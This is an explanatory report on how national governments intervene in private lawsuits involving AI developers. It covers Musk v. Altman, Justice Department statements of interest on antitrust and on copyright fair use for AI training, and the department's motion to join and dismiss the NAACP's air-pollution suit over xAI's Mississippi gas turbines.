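# Government intervention in private disputes involving strategically important AI developers

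## What government intervention in a private dispute means, and why AI developers attract it

Companies that train the most capable AI models are often in legal disputes with former founders, competitors, publishers and people who live near their power plants. Most of these cases proceed like any other civil suit. Occasionally, a national government cares how one ends because it uses the company's models, wants the company to stay ahead of foreign rivals, or expects the ruling to bind a whole industry. If the government acts to influence the result, it is intervening in a private dispute.

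A private dispute here means a conflict in which neither side is the national government. It may be a lawsuit, a contract disagreement or a boardroom conflict, as in 2023, when the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired their chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned to the job days later. If a defence ministry cancels a developer's contract and the developer sues, the dispute is not private, because the government is a party from the start. In a private dispute, the government usually has no claim of its own before the court, so it needs a reason to intervene and the legal power to do so.

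Intervention means any government act intended to affect how a private dispute ends. A judge who decides the case is not intervening, even though courts are part of the state, and a general law does not count merely because it helps one side. Intent is sometimes hard to establish. Officials seldom announce that they want a particular litigant to win, so outsiders have to infer the purpose from the timing of an act and from who gained by it. Lawyers also use "intervention" for the narrower step of joining a lawsuit, which this report calls "intervention as a party".

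### Musk v. Altman, from complaint to appeal

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and contributed $38 million in its first years, the Associated Press reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left the board in 2018, launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and in 2024 sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, later became a defendant. Musk argued that the founders had taken money for a charity and then used the charity for private profit. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not control it.

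A civil lawsuit opens with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's claims. Musk pleaded 26 claims. Since a trial may be years away, a plaintiff can also ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are in the meantime. The judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win, whether delay would cause harm that could not be compensated with money, what hardship each side would face, and what serves the public interest. In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring as a for-profit business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in Oakland, California, refused in March 2025 because he had not shown that he was likely to win. According to Fortune (2025), she offered him a fast trial instead, "given the public interest at stake". A month later she put his antitrust claims over OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft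 on hold indefinitely, as Atkins (2025) reported in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*.

The judge next rules on the law. On a motion to dismiss, she assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy. On a motion for summary judgment, after the two sides have exchanged evidence, she decides whether any factual disagreement is left for a trial. Gonzalez Rogers threw out the claims Musk had brought on the nonprofit's behalf because he had no standing, or legal right, to sue for it. In January 2026 she sent the core of the case to trial. Four claims against OpenAI remained by early April, according to the company's court filing responding to Musk's final list of remedies (OpenAI, 2026). Only two were left at the verdict: breach of charitable trust, and unjust enrichment, a gain that the law makes a defendant give back.

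The trial began on 27 April 2026. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had split it into liability and remedies phases and limited the jury to an advisory role, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. On 18 May, the nine jurors took about two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, including the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, so neither she nor the jury decided whether anyone had betrayed a charity.

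Had Musk won, the remedy would have reached well beyond the people in the courtroom. In April Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, listed five orders that he would seek:

- a permanent injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments on safety and open research, with the court keeping jurisdiction over any later product release, fundraising or corporate deal that touched on them;
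- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company;
- the return to the charity of the two men's personal gains;
- the return to the charity of all other gains from the for-profit business, Microsoft's included;
- the undoing of the restructuring, which OpenAI had completed in October 2025.

Accounts differ on how much money Musk sought. Fortune (2026) gave the sum as up to $134 billion shortly before the trial. Goldman and Taha (2026), in *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*, both put it at $150 billion, and Taha described it as a claim on OpenAI and Microsoft together. The lower figure is better supported because it comes from a calculation by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan. He calculated OpenAI's part of the total by multiplying the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share and by the portion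 he credited to Musk's contributions. The $134 billion is about 3,500 times what Musk gave. Until April, as OpenAI sharply pointed out, Musk had wanted the money for himself; the amended notice directed all of it to the charity. Schrager reported in the Daily Journal that Wazzan, the first witness of the remedies phase, had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted to tell the judge that the jury was back.

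The last stage is the appeal. American courts strongly prefer a single appeal after a final judgment because the parties could otherwise prolong a case by appealing every ruling, as EPIC, a US privacy group, explains in its account of a suit against Meta. Musk said after the verdict that he would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. When he should have sued is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely disturb findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers made the same point from the bench and said she had been ready to "dismiss on the spot". The jury was advisory, which is unusual and complicates the appeal a little. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law for *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so Musk would be attacking the judge's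 own finding.

Musk's antitrust claims were still pending after he lost on the charity claims. At the start of July 2026, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and every other claim that had not reached final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Days later, Musk won an order that could lead to her considering the antitrust claims in a second phase, though Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubted that they would get far before a sceptical judge. An appeal had also been announced by then.

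The federal government seems to have stayed out of the charity claims, though it filed a brief on antitrust questions in the case in 2025. Neither side mentioned a federal position on the charity claims when they argued over remedies in April 2026, and the reports of the verdict don't mention one either. A federal brief on those claims would have been public and hard for reporters to miss, so the lack of any mention is fairly good evidence that none exists. The officials who shaped the charity dispute were the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who approved the restructuring after more than a year of review.

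### Where in a lawsuit a government can act

Some kinds of intervention belong to a particular stage of a case. In the United States, the mildest of these is the statement of interest, a brief the Justice Department may file in a case where the government is not a party. The much stronger state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security.

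| Stage | What happens | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff sets out the claims | Ask to join the case as a party, now or later |
| Early injunction | The judge decides whether to freeze matters until trial | File a statement of interest on the law or the public interest |
| Ruling on the law | The judge decides which claims go forward | File a statement of interest on the legal question; claim state secrets, which can end a case |
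| Trial | The judge or jury decides the facts | Withhold secret evidence |
| Remedy | The judge decides what the loser must do or pay | Argue for a narrower order, or for money in place of an injunction |
| Appeal | Higher judges look for errors | File a brief supporting one side or neither |

A government can use other tools at any time, regardless of what stage a court case has reached. It can issue an emergency order that overrides a contract, block a change of ownership, broker a settlement or pass a statute. These are the only tools it has in a boardroom fight that never reaches court.

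An early brief on the law takes little work and may influence many similar cases, but it commits the government before anyone has tested the facts. If the government waits until the remedy stage, it can limit itself to the consequences and leave the court to decide who was right. In Musk v. Altman, waiting did no harm, because the charity claims failed on the time limit before the judge had to choose a remedy. But if Judge Gonzalez Rogers had granted the preliminary injunction in March 2025, OpenAI's restructuring would have stopped at once, and a government that cared about the restructuring but had waited would have been arguing against an order already in force.

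### The other disputes

Rivals sue each other over trade secrets, usually after an engineer changes jobs. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets through a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li. Another federal judge in California, Rita Lin, dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). xAI appealed in July. Apple also sued OpenAI over trade secrets that month, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. By the autumn OpenAI was telling the court that one of its own former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple.

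AI developers also fight over distribution, meaning how a model reaches users. xAI, now part of SpaceX and appearing in court as SpaceXAI, brought an antitrust suit in Texas over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. It settled with Apple in September 2026 but continued the suit against OpenAI. The judge would not let OpenAI see the settlement terms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. Many private disputes end in a confidential settlement, with no ruling for others to rely on.

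Publishers, authors and programmers object to the use of their work as training data. Authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. In September 2026 a group of anonymous programmers lost an appeal against OpenAI and Microsoft over source code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the court ruled on a narrow ground: the programmers had not made clear to it that they were pursuing a theory about what goes into an AI system. The ruling therefore does little to settle the larger question of training on other people's work.

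Finally, neighbours object to the gas turbines and power plants that supply data centres. Some pollution laws allow citizen suits, in which private people enforce a public rule such as an emissions limit. The sums are small next to Musk's $134 billion, but the remedy can be more disruptive. A judge who orders turbines off may cut power to the machines that run a model, and a government agency that relies on the model would notice that sooner than a change in OpenAI's shareholders.

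### Five conditions that might bring a government in

National governments seem likely to take an interest in only some of these disputes. Five conditions might explain which ones. Each is a hypothesis with a testable implication.

1. The remedy would halt a service that the government uses. Governments should then show up mainly when a court is considering an injunction, and rarely when only money is at stake.
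2. The legal question affects the whole industry. In that case one would expect early briefs on the law, sometimes in support of neither side, and sometimes in cases where the particular developer hardly matters.
3. A foreign party may gain control of the developer or its technology. The government would probably act on the ownership directly and leave the lawsuit alone.
4. No substitute supplier exists. An agency that can move to another company's model within weeks has little reason to rescue the first one.
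5. A litigant has political access. The government's position would then follow the person, and officials might take opposite views of the same legal question depending on who was asking.

In Musk v. Altman, the federal government commented on the antitrust claims but apparently not on the charity claims. This is consistent with the idea that governments are drawn into disputes that raise industry-wide questions. Several large technology companies have alliances like the one between OpenAI and Microsoft, and federal antitrust enforcers were already examining them, whereas the charity claims concerned promises among a handful of founders. But the division of legal responsibilities could also explain the pattern. Federal agencies enforce antitrust law and states supervise charities, so the government would have acted the same way even if nobody in Washington had considered the wider industry.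 One case is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The case gives less support to the other conditions. Musk's remedies would have put future product releases under a judge's supervision but would not have shut down ChatGPT. No foreign buyer was involved. On substitutes, Gonzalez Rogers said after the trial that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*).

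Political access is the hardest condition to test because no official will admit to acting for a friend. Musk plainly had access: on 14 May 2026, the day the liability phase ended in Oakland, he attended a welcoming ceremony in Beijing with President Trump and President Xi. He lost four days later, with no sign of federal help on the charity claims. Access evidently does not guarantee intervention, but it might still make the difference when another condition also holds or when only one side has it.

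## Advising the judge: statements of interest

The Justice Department has filed statements of interest in two large cases against OpenAI. In January 2025 it wrote about the antitrust questions in Musk's suit, in terms that helped Musk. In September 2026 it wrote about the copyright questions in the suits that authors and newspapers had brought in New York, and backed OpenAI.

### What section 517 allows

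The Justice Department files statements of interest under 28 U.S.C. section 517, a short federal statute that lets the Attorney General send the department's lawyers to "attend to the interests of the United States" in a pending suit. Congress did not define those interests or set a deadline, and the lawyers do not need the judge's permission. The New York brief, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), cites a 2017 Florida ruling on both points.

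An amicus (friend-of-the-court) brief also comes from an outsider, but a private group normally needs the judge's permission to file one. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the New York cases, approved 56 amicus briefs on 6 November 2026. The government had already filed its brief on 1 September, three days before the Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs asked for summary judgment.

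Congress allows junior as well as senior officials to file statements of interest, so the rank of the people named on a brief gives some indication of how important the case is to the government. The Musk brief listed Doha Mekki, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, her staff, and lawyers from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law. The New York brief listed Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, Brett Shumate, who runs the Civil Division, and a senior aide to Woodward. Matthew Sag, a law professor who writes about copyright and AI, was unsure whether the names on the New York brief were normal, but it did not strike him as "a routine submission". He added that the government generally uses these statements sparingly.

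A statement of interest is legal argument and does not bind the judge. Stein can ignore it, as Sag pointed out in the same post in which he called the filing a huge victory for OpenAI. The government also lacks the rights of a party, so it cannot call witnesses, demand documents or appeal. But it risks little, because if one judge rejects its argument, it can make the same argument to another.

### The antitrust brief in Musk's case

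Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, forbids one person to serve as a director or officer of two competing companies at the same time, an overlap known as an interlocking directorate, or interlock. Someone on both boards could pass one company's plans to the other or help the two coordinate. Congress banned the overlap outright to prevent this, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that competition suffered. As of January 2025, the ban covered only companies with more than about $48.6 million in capital, and it did not apply if either company's competing sales were below about $4.9 million or below 2% of its total sales.

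Musk alleged two interlocks between OpenAI and Microsoft. Reid Hoffman, an investor, sat on both boards until March 2023. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive, was a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. The defendants answered that the claim was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide, because both interlocks had ended.

The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) disputed that answer. A defendant who stops breaking the law after being caught could start again once the case is over, so courts place a heavy burden on the defendant to show that a repeat is not reasonably likely. The agencies relied on *TRW*, a 1981 decision of the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the Oakland court. The director in *TRW* had resigned, decided not to stand again and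 sworn to avoid such posts in future, but the judges still let the case go on. The agencies also argued that a company may keep a rival's confidential information after the shared director leaves, and that the information can distort competition for as long as it stays sensitive.

They made three other points:

- A company cannot escape section 8 by sending an agent or an "observer" to a competitor's board, because a court should look at what the person does there and not at the title.
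- Interlocks can also count as unfair competition under California law, because state courts look for guidance to section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal ban on unfair methods of competition.
- An agreement to starve a rival of funds can be an illegal group boycott even if a company at another level of the market organised it and nobody made a formal agreement. Musk had alleged that OpenAI told its investors not to fund competitors such as xAI.

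Each of these points helped Musk, but the agencies wrote that they took no position on the facts he alleged or on whether he should get his injunction. Reuters' *US supports Musk argument in OpenAI lawsuit* puts the government on Musk's side in its headline, then explains in the text that the agencies were not expressing an opinion on the case. Both descriptions are defensible, because the agencies favored Musk's side on the law but were neutral about what OpenAI had done.

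The agencies had their own reasons for taking this position. They had recently undone or prevented interlocks involving at least two dozen companies, and a ruling that a resignation ends the matter would have made the ban much harder to enforce. They twice asked the judge to "avoid holding otherwise", which suggests they were more worried about the precedent than the parties. *Disconnecting Companies* (2025), a client note from the law firm BCLP, instead called the brief a late push to widen liability, since the agencies filed it ten days before a new president took office. That criticism seems fairest on the question of board observers, because the cases the agencies cited dealt mainly with agents and directors.

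FTC commissioner Ferguson (2025) wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that he was glad to see the FTC defending Musk's interests "after a multi-year war against Elon Musk". Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, joined his statement. Ferguson would have dropped the brief's argument about California law, because a ruling on a state statute could not affect how the FTC enforces its own statute, and he doubted that the brief described section 5 correctly. He still supported the filing because of the other issues. His statement is some evidence that Musk's standing with officials mattered to two of the people who approved the brief, but it isn't evidence about the outgoing officials who wrote it.

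At the hearing on 4 February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's claim of irreparable harm a "stretch" but voiced concern about the two board members linked to Microsoft (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025). A month later she refused the injunction and dismissed the section 8 claim. Her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) does not mention the government's brief.

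The agencies had addressed mootness, which concerns whether a valid claim has since lost its point, but the judge considered standing, which concerns whether the plaintiff had a valid claim when he filed it. Musk added the section 8 claim in November 2024, four months after Templeton left and more than a year and a half after Hoffman did. The judge wrote that "[t]here was no claim to moot" because no interlock was in place by then and there was no evidence that one was about to return.

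The agencies had relied on *TRW* and on an older Supreme Court case, *W.T. Grant*, in which the director resigned only after the complaint. Gonzalez Rogers held that a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *Steel Co.*, had since limited both. In *Steel Co.* the US government, also writing as a friend of the court, had tried to use the same presumption about repeat offenders to establish standing. The justices called that "an immense and unacceptable stretch". The agencies' brief in Musk's case does not cite *Steel Co.*

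The boycott claim failed for lack of evidence. The judge relied on the same recent Ninth Circuit cases as the agencies, but xAI's main evidence was three news articles, and it had raised more than $11 billion despite the alleged boycott. The agencies' silence on the facts may have weakened Musk's case. His lawyers argued that the directors had left because the agencies were suspicious, but the judge found no concrete evidence of any suspicion. The agencies could presumably have said whether they were suspicious in the twelve pages they filed.

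### The copyright brief in New York

Stein is handling about a dozen suits together. The plaintiffs include The New York Times, other news publishers and a proposed class of authors led by the Authors Guild. The publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The plaintiffs all object that OpenAI copied their work to train its models. OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft reply that the copying was fair use.

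Fair use is an exception to copyright. An author normally controls who may copy a work, but a court can excuse copying that serves the aims of copyright law without replacing the original. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors together:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the defendant used;
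4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

On the first factor, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new or has a different purpose from the original. A parody of a song is usually transformative, but a pirated copy is not.

The Justice Department divided the making of a language model into three stages: collecting text, training the model on it, and letting users generate answers. The department asked Stein to judge each stage separately and offered a view only on training. It left open whether OpenAI had obtained its copies lawfully and whether particular answers infringe. It also denied having authorised any of the copying; authorisation would have raised a separate legal issue.

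The department's main legal argument is that training is transformative. A newspaper publishes an article to inform its readers, whereas a developer copies it so that a model can learn statistical patterns in language. The department took the phrase "transformative—spectacularly so" from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 decision in California, but it relied most on *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which the federal appeals court above Stein allowed Google to scan whole books so that people could search them. That case also helped the department with the third factor. OpenAI copied entire works, which would normally count against it, but the judges in *Google* had considered how much of the text reached the public, and training alone doesn't make any of the text public.

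The department's other legal argument is about **market dilution**, the theory that AI models can harm authors by flooding the market with competing books and articles, even if none of them copies any particular work. Judge Vince Chhabria set out the theory in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another 2025 case in California, although Meta won it. The department called his reasoning "deeply flawed" and argued that copyright protects an author's expression but doesn't let anyone own a genre. The writer Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and the department claimed that, by Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published.

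The comparison with Didion leaves out scale, which was what worried Chhabria. Didion was one writer and could not produce large numbers of books quickly. The department addresses scale a page later, arguing that if the technology calls for new copyright principles, elected representatives should write them. That is a respectable legal position, but it means the Didion example shows only that dilution would be a strange rule for human writers.

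The Copyright Office disagrees. Its May 2025 report endorsed a version of the dilution theory and, according to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, treated fair use in AI training as a question that depends on the facts of each case. Soon afterwards the Trump administration tried to remove the office's head, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter. She sued, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to suspend an order that kept her in office. The Justice Department told Stein to give her view no deference, citing *Loper Bright*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The same rule applies to the views of the department, which does not administer copyright law.

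The remaining arguments are about policy. The department predicted that if developers had to pay for training text, only the largest technology companies could afford it, and the money would go mostly to publishers with large archives. It called such fees "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". But it declined to say whether a licensing system would be workable and did not estimate what licences would cost, so Stein has little to test the prediction against. The tone is also unusual. To show that AI helps independent writers, the department cited one who had used a model to criticise the Times's reporting on how much water data centres consume.

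The department argued that national security was at stake because the armed forces and intelligence agencies need advanced AI, strict copyright rules would slow the American companies that build it, and foreign rivals, who do not reliably respect American copyright, would gain. The evidence for the first claim is a presidential order of June 2026 and a 2022 warning from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. There is little beyond assertion for the second. The department did not name a government system that would stop working, or claim that an agency depends on OpenAI in particular. It wrote in a footnote that its case did not depend on whether paid licensing would threaten the industry's existence.

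National security is not one of the four fair use factors, but courts can consider some policy arguments under the fourth, which the Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) can include the public benefits of copying. The department made such an argument near the end of its brief, where it pointed out that officials could use models to analyse facts reported in the Times. It is doubtful how much this argument helps, because the Court asked, among other things, whether the benefits related to copyright's concern with creative expression, and better intelligence analysis has little to do with that. Sag thought it would be surprising if a judge gave national security as the reason for reading section 107 one way or the other, but not if it counted "below the surface".

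### Who asked for the briefs

Neither brief names anyone who asked for it. The antitrust agencies wrote that they were responding to Musk's motion, and the copyright brief cites the government's interests but mentions no request. Private amici in the federal appeals courts must disclose whether a party's lawyers helped write or pay for their briefs, but the rule exempts the federal government. A company could therefore lobby for a statement of interest without leaving any sign of it in the court file.

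The copyright brief can be explained without assuming that anyone requested it. The White House had already published a policy framework in March 2026 stating that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, and the department quoted it to Stein. The brief is also consistent with the idea that governments intervene when a legal question affects a whole industry. The department discussed only the Times and OpenAI "to simplify", and noted that its arguments applied to the other parties too. A win for OpenAI on training would help every company, including Musk's, that trains models on other people's text.

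### The opposing case, and the other briefs

Copyright owners reject nearly every step of the department's argument. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, told Stein in an amicus brief that AI training is not transformative and might be unfair even if it were. It argued that developers can already buy licences for training and that losing those sales is a legally recognised harm. It also argued that AI differs from the book-scanning and software cases, and that Google's search tool is a poor guide to a product that generates text. It asked Stein to weigh the knowing use of pirated copies heavily against fair use, an issue the department had not addressed.

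Both sides rely on *Warhol*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait based on another artist's photograph. The department cited it for the rule that courts must examine each use separately. The Copyright Alliance cited it to show that the older cases on transformative use are weaker than they look. Stein could accept both readings and would still have to decide what training is for.

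Sag agrees with most of the government's brief but thinks it separates training from output too strictly. He wrote that they are different acts, but that what a model produces can be evidence of what the training was for. He imagined a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produced new stories copying Rowling's characters, plots and wording. It would be artificial, he argued, to call the training transformative and ignore the stories. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) proposed judging whether training is transformative by what the model produces under realistic conditions.

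The difference between the department's approach and Sag's may not change the result on the present evidence. The Times alleges that ChatGPT can reproduce parts of its articles. The department would disregard that when judging the training, while Sag would consider it but give little weight to copies that appear only under abnormal conditions. The difference would matter for a model that often reproduced its sources in ordinary use. Sag's approach seems better in that case, because the department's rule would excuse the training however much the model copied.

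Sag also thinks the department missed its best argument on licensing. Collective licences work for songs, which involve millions of rights, but he does not believe they could cover the billions involved in training a leading model. The Copyright Alliance points to licences that developers have already bought. Sag replies that those deals cover only a tiny fraction of the data. This is a factual dispute, and the parties' evidence should help Stein resolve it more than the government's brief can.

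Some authors later supported the department on dilution. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, described the brief of the Authors Alliance, a group that wants fair use to keep protecting research and creative reuse. The group warned that a rule written for AI would spread beyond it. Authors also build on earlier books, so a court that accepted dilution could later apply it to them. This answers the point about scale better than Didion does, because it explains why a judge who worries about AI might still hesitate to adopt the theory.

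The number of briefs on each side does little to settle the dispute. Harfield's (2026) review of the amicus briefs found that most of the 52 filed by early November supported the copyright owners, but she was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which had filed one of them. Rijo reported that OpenAI cited 20 briefs in its favour, including the government's. A company can use a statement of interest in this way, citing it to the judge as the view of the United States, which carries more weight than the view of another technology firm.

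Stein has not ruled. According to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), the two sides had finished their written arguments by 24 November, and the court still had to schedule a hearing. Sag noted in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's decision will be the first on AI training in the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

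### How often judges follow the government

Researchers usually measure the influence of government briefs by a success rate, the share of cases in which the side the government supported won. Most of this research covers the Supreme Court, where the Solicitor General argues for the government and the side he or she backs wins more often than not. That pattern may not hold for trial judges, who often decide on the evidence, as Gonzalez Rogers did with the boycott claim. Only one of the two OpenAI briefs has been followed by a ruling, which Musk lost, so there are too few outcomes to calculate a success rate for them.

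A high success rate would be weak evidence that the briefs influence courts, because the government chooses where to file. Suppose the department picks 20 cases in which precedent already favours its view, and its side would have won 16 of them without any help. If it wins those 16, its success rate is 80% even though its briefs changed no results. Now suppose it picks 20 hard cases in which its side would have won only six, and it wins ten. Its success rate is only 50%, although its briefs changed four results. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher would need similar cases in which the government did not file, and those are hard to find when it tends to file in the important ones.

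Success is also hard to define. The antitrust agencies asked the judge not to rule that a resignation ends a section 8 claim, and she made no such ruling, but they never asked for Musk to win. A researcher who recorded only which side won would count the case as a defeat for the agencies, although it might be a success when measured against their request. Nothing in the order suggests, however, that the brief had any effect. The order also weakened the agencies' favourite precedent, at least for private plaintiffs who sue after a director has left.

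The New York case will present the opposite difficulty. If Stein rules for the developers on training, the brief will look successful, but he might well have done so without it, since the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had both ruled that way more than a year before the department wrote to him. His ruling would be better evidence of the brief's influence if he relied on something that only the government could credibly offer, such as its view of what national security requires. Sag guesses that a judge would not put that in writing, in which case researchers could not detect the influence even if it were real.

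## Joining the lawsuit and trying to end it

A statement of interest leaves the plaintiffs in control of their lawsuit. In June 2026 the Justice Department went much further in a Mississippi case in which the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was suing xAI over air pollution. The department asked to join the case on the NAACP's side and then to dismiss it.

In most private disputes, a government request to end the lawsuit would make no sense. When Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets, Apple owns the secrets and decides whether to settle. But some plaintiffs enforce a public right, one that everyone shares, such as a limit on air pollution or a charity's duty to keep to its purpose. Officials usually enforce these rights, so they can argue that the claim belongs to the government and that a private plaintiff must give it up when asked. This gives them a better reason to take over than they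 have in any other kind of private lawsuit.

### How a government becomes a party

Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs who may join a federal lawsuit. The judge must admit anyone to whom a federal statute gives an unconditional right to intervene. She must also admit a person whose interests the case could damage, unless someone already in the case adequately represents those interests. She may admit others at her discretion, including an agency that administers a law one of the parties relies on. Anyone who joins must file a pleading, which states a claim or a defence, and can then present evidence, question witnesses and appeal like any other party.

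The Clean Air Act, which has allowed citizen suits since 1970, contains an unconditional right of this kind. The administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may intervene in these suits at any time. For most claims, the plaintiff must give 60 days' notice to the EPA, the state and the alleged polluter before suing. The citizen cannot sue if the EPA or the state has already brought its own case and is pursuing it diligently. A plaintiff who wins can get an order that makes the polluter comply, but the civil penalties go to the US Treasury.

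### The Southaven turbines

Grok, xAI's model, depends partly on Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Its electricity comes from gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it would not need air permits for them. The regulator considered the turbines mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP alleges that xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, installed the turbines between August and December.

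The NAACP and its Mississippi conference gave notice on 13 February 2026 and sued 60 days later, on 14 April. By then, according to their complaint, the plant had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. They estimated that it could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a case page by Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP, adds estimates of up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, and puts the plant half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Nobody has measured the turbines' actual emissions, but a plant's potential emissions usually determine whether it needs a major permit.

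xAI continued to add turbines after the suit began. Gizmodo's *Under Trump, DOJ Moves to Intervene in NAACP Lawsuit* gives 57 by the middle of May. In June the plaintiffs' lawyers counted 59 and raised their estimate to more than 5,300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, in Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI*. By October there were 69, as Katherine Lin of Mississippi Today reported in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

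The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI obtained permits and installed pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting from the day of the suit to the end of October would cost at most about $25 million. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, plans to spend roughly $2 billion on mobile turbines and related equipment, so a shutdown is the greater threat. On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction against the turbines.

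### The motion to join and dismiss

A week later the Justice Department told the court it was considering getting involved. In the notice, quoted by Wittenberg (2026) in *DOJ says it might help Musk in lawsuit over AI pollution*, the department cited its "priorities with respect to promotion of artificial intelligence infrastructure". The same day, Musk got off Air Force One in China with members of the president's family. Judge Debra Brown gave the government until 15 June to file and set a hearing on the injunction for 24 August.

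In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice combined two procedural rules:

1. The Clean Air Act gives the government an unconditional right to intervene, so under Rule 24 the judge had to let it in. It chose to enter as a plaintiff.
2. A party that intervenes by right has the same status as an original party.
3. Under Rule 41, a plaintiff can drop a case without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or a motion for summary judgment. xAI had filed neither.
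4. The government could therefore drop the whole case, even if the NAACP objected, and prevent it from bringing the same claims again.

The last step doesn't follow from the other three, because Rule 41 lets a plaintiff drop its own case but not normally another plaintiff's. To justify that step, the department argued that Congress had made the government the main enforcer of the Act and citizens a supplement. It relied on *Gwaltney*, a 1987 Supreme Court decision about the similar Clean Water Act. The justices had imagined the EPA ordering a polluter to comply and agreeing in return not to seek penalties, a bargain that a citizen would undercut by then suing for those penalties.

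In *Gwaltney*'s example, though, the EPA had done something about the pollution, whereas it has brought no case against xAI. The department answered that it had considered enforcement and decided against it, and that this was also a way of exercising its responsibility. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* found this step "largely unexplained", since Congress let the government block a citizen suit by prosecuting diligently, and the department proposed to block one without prosecuting. According to the same analysis, the United States had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it.

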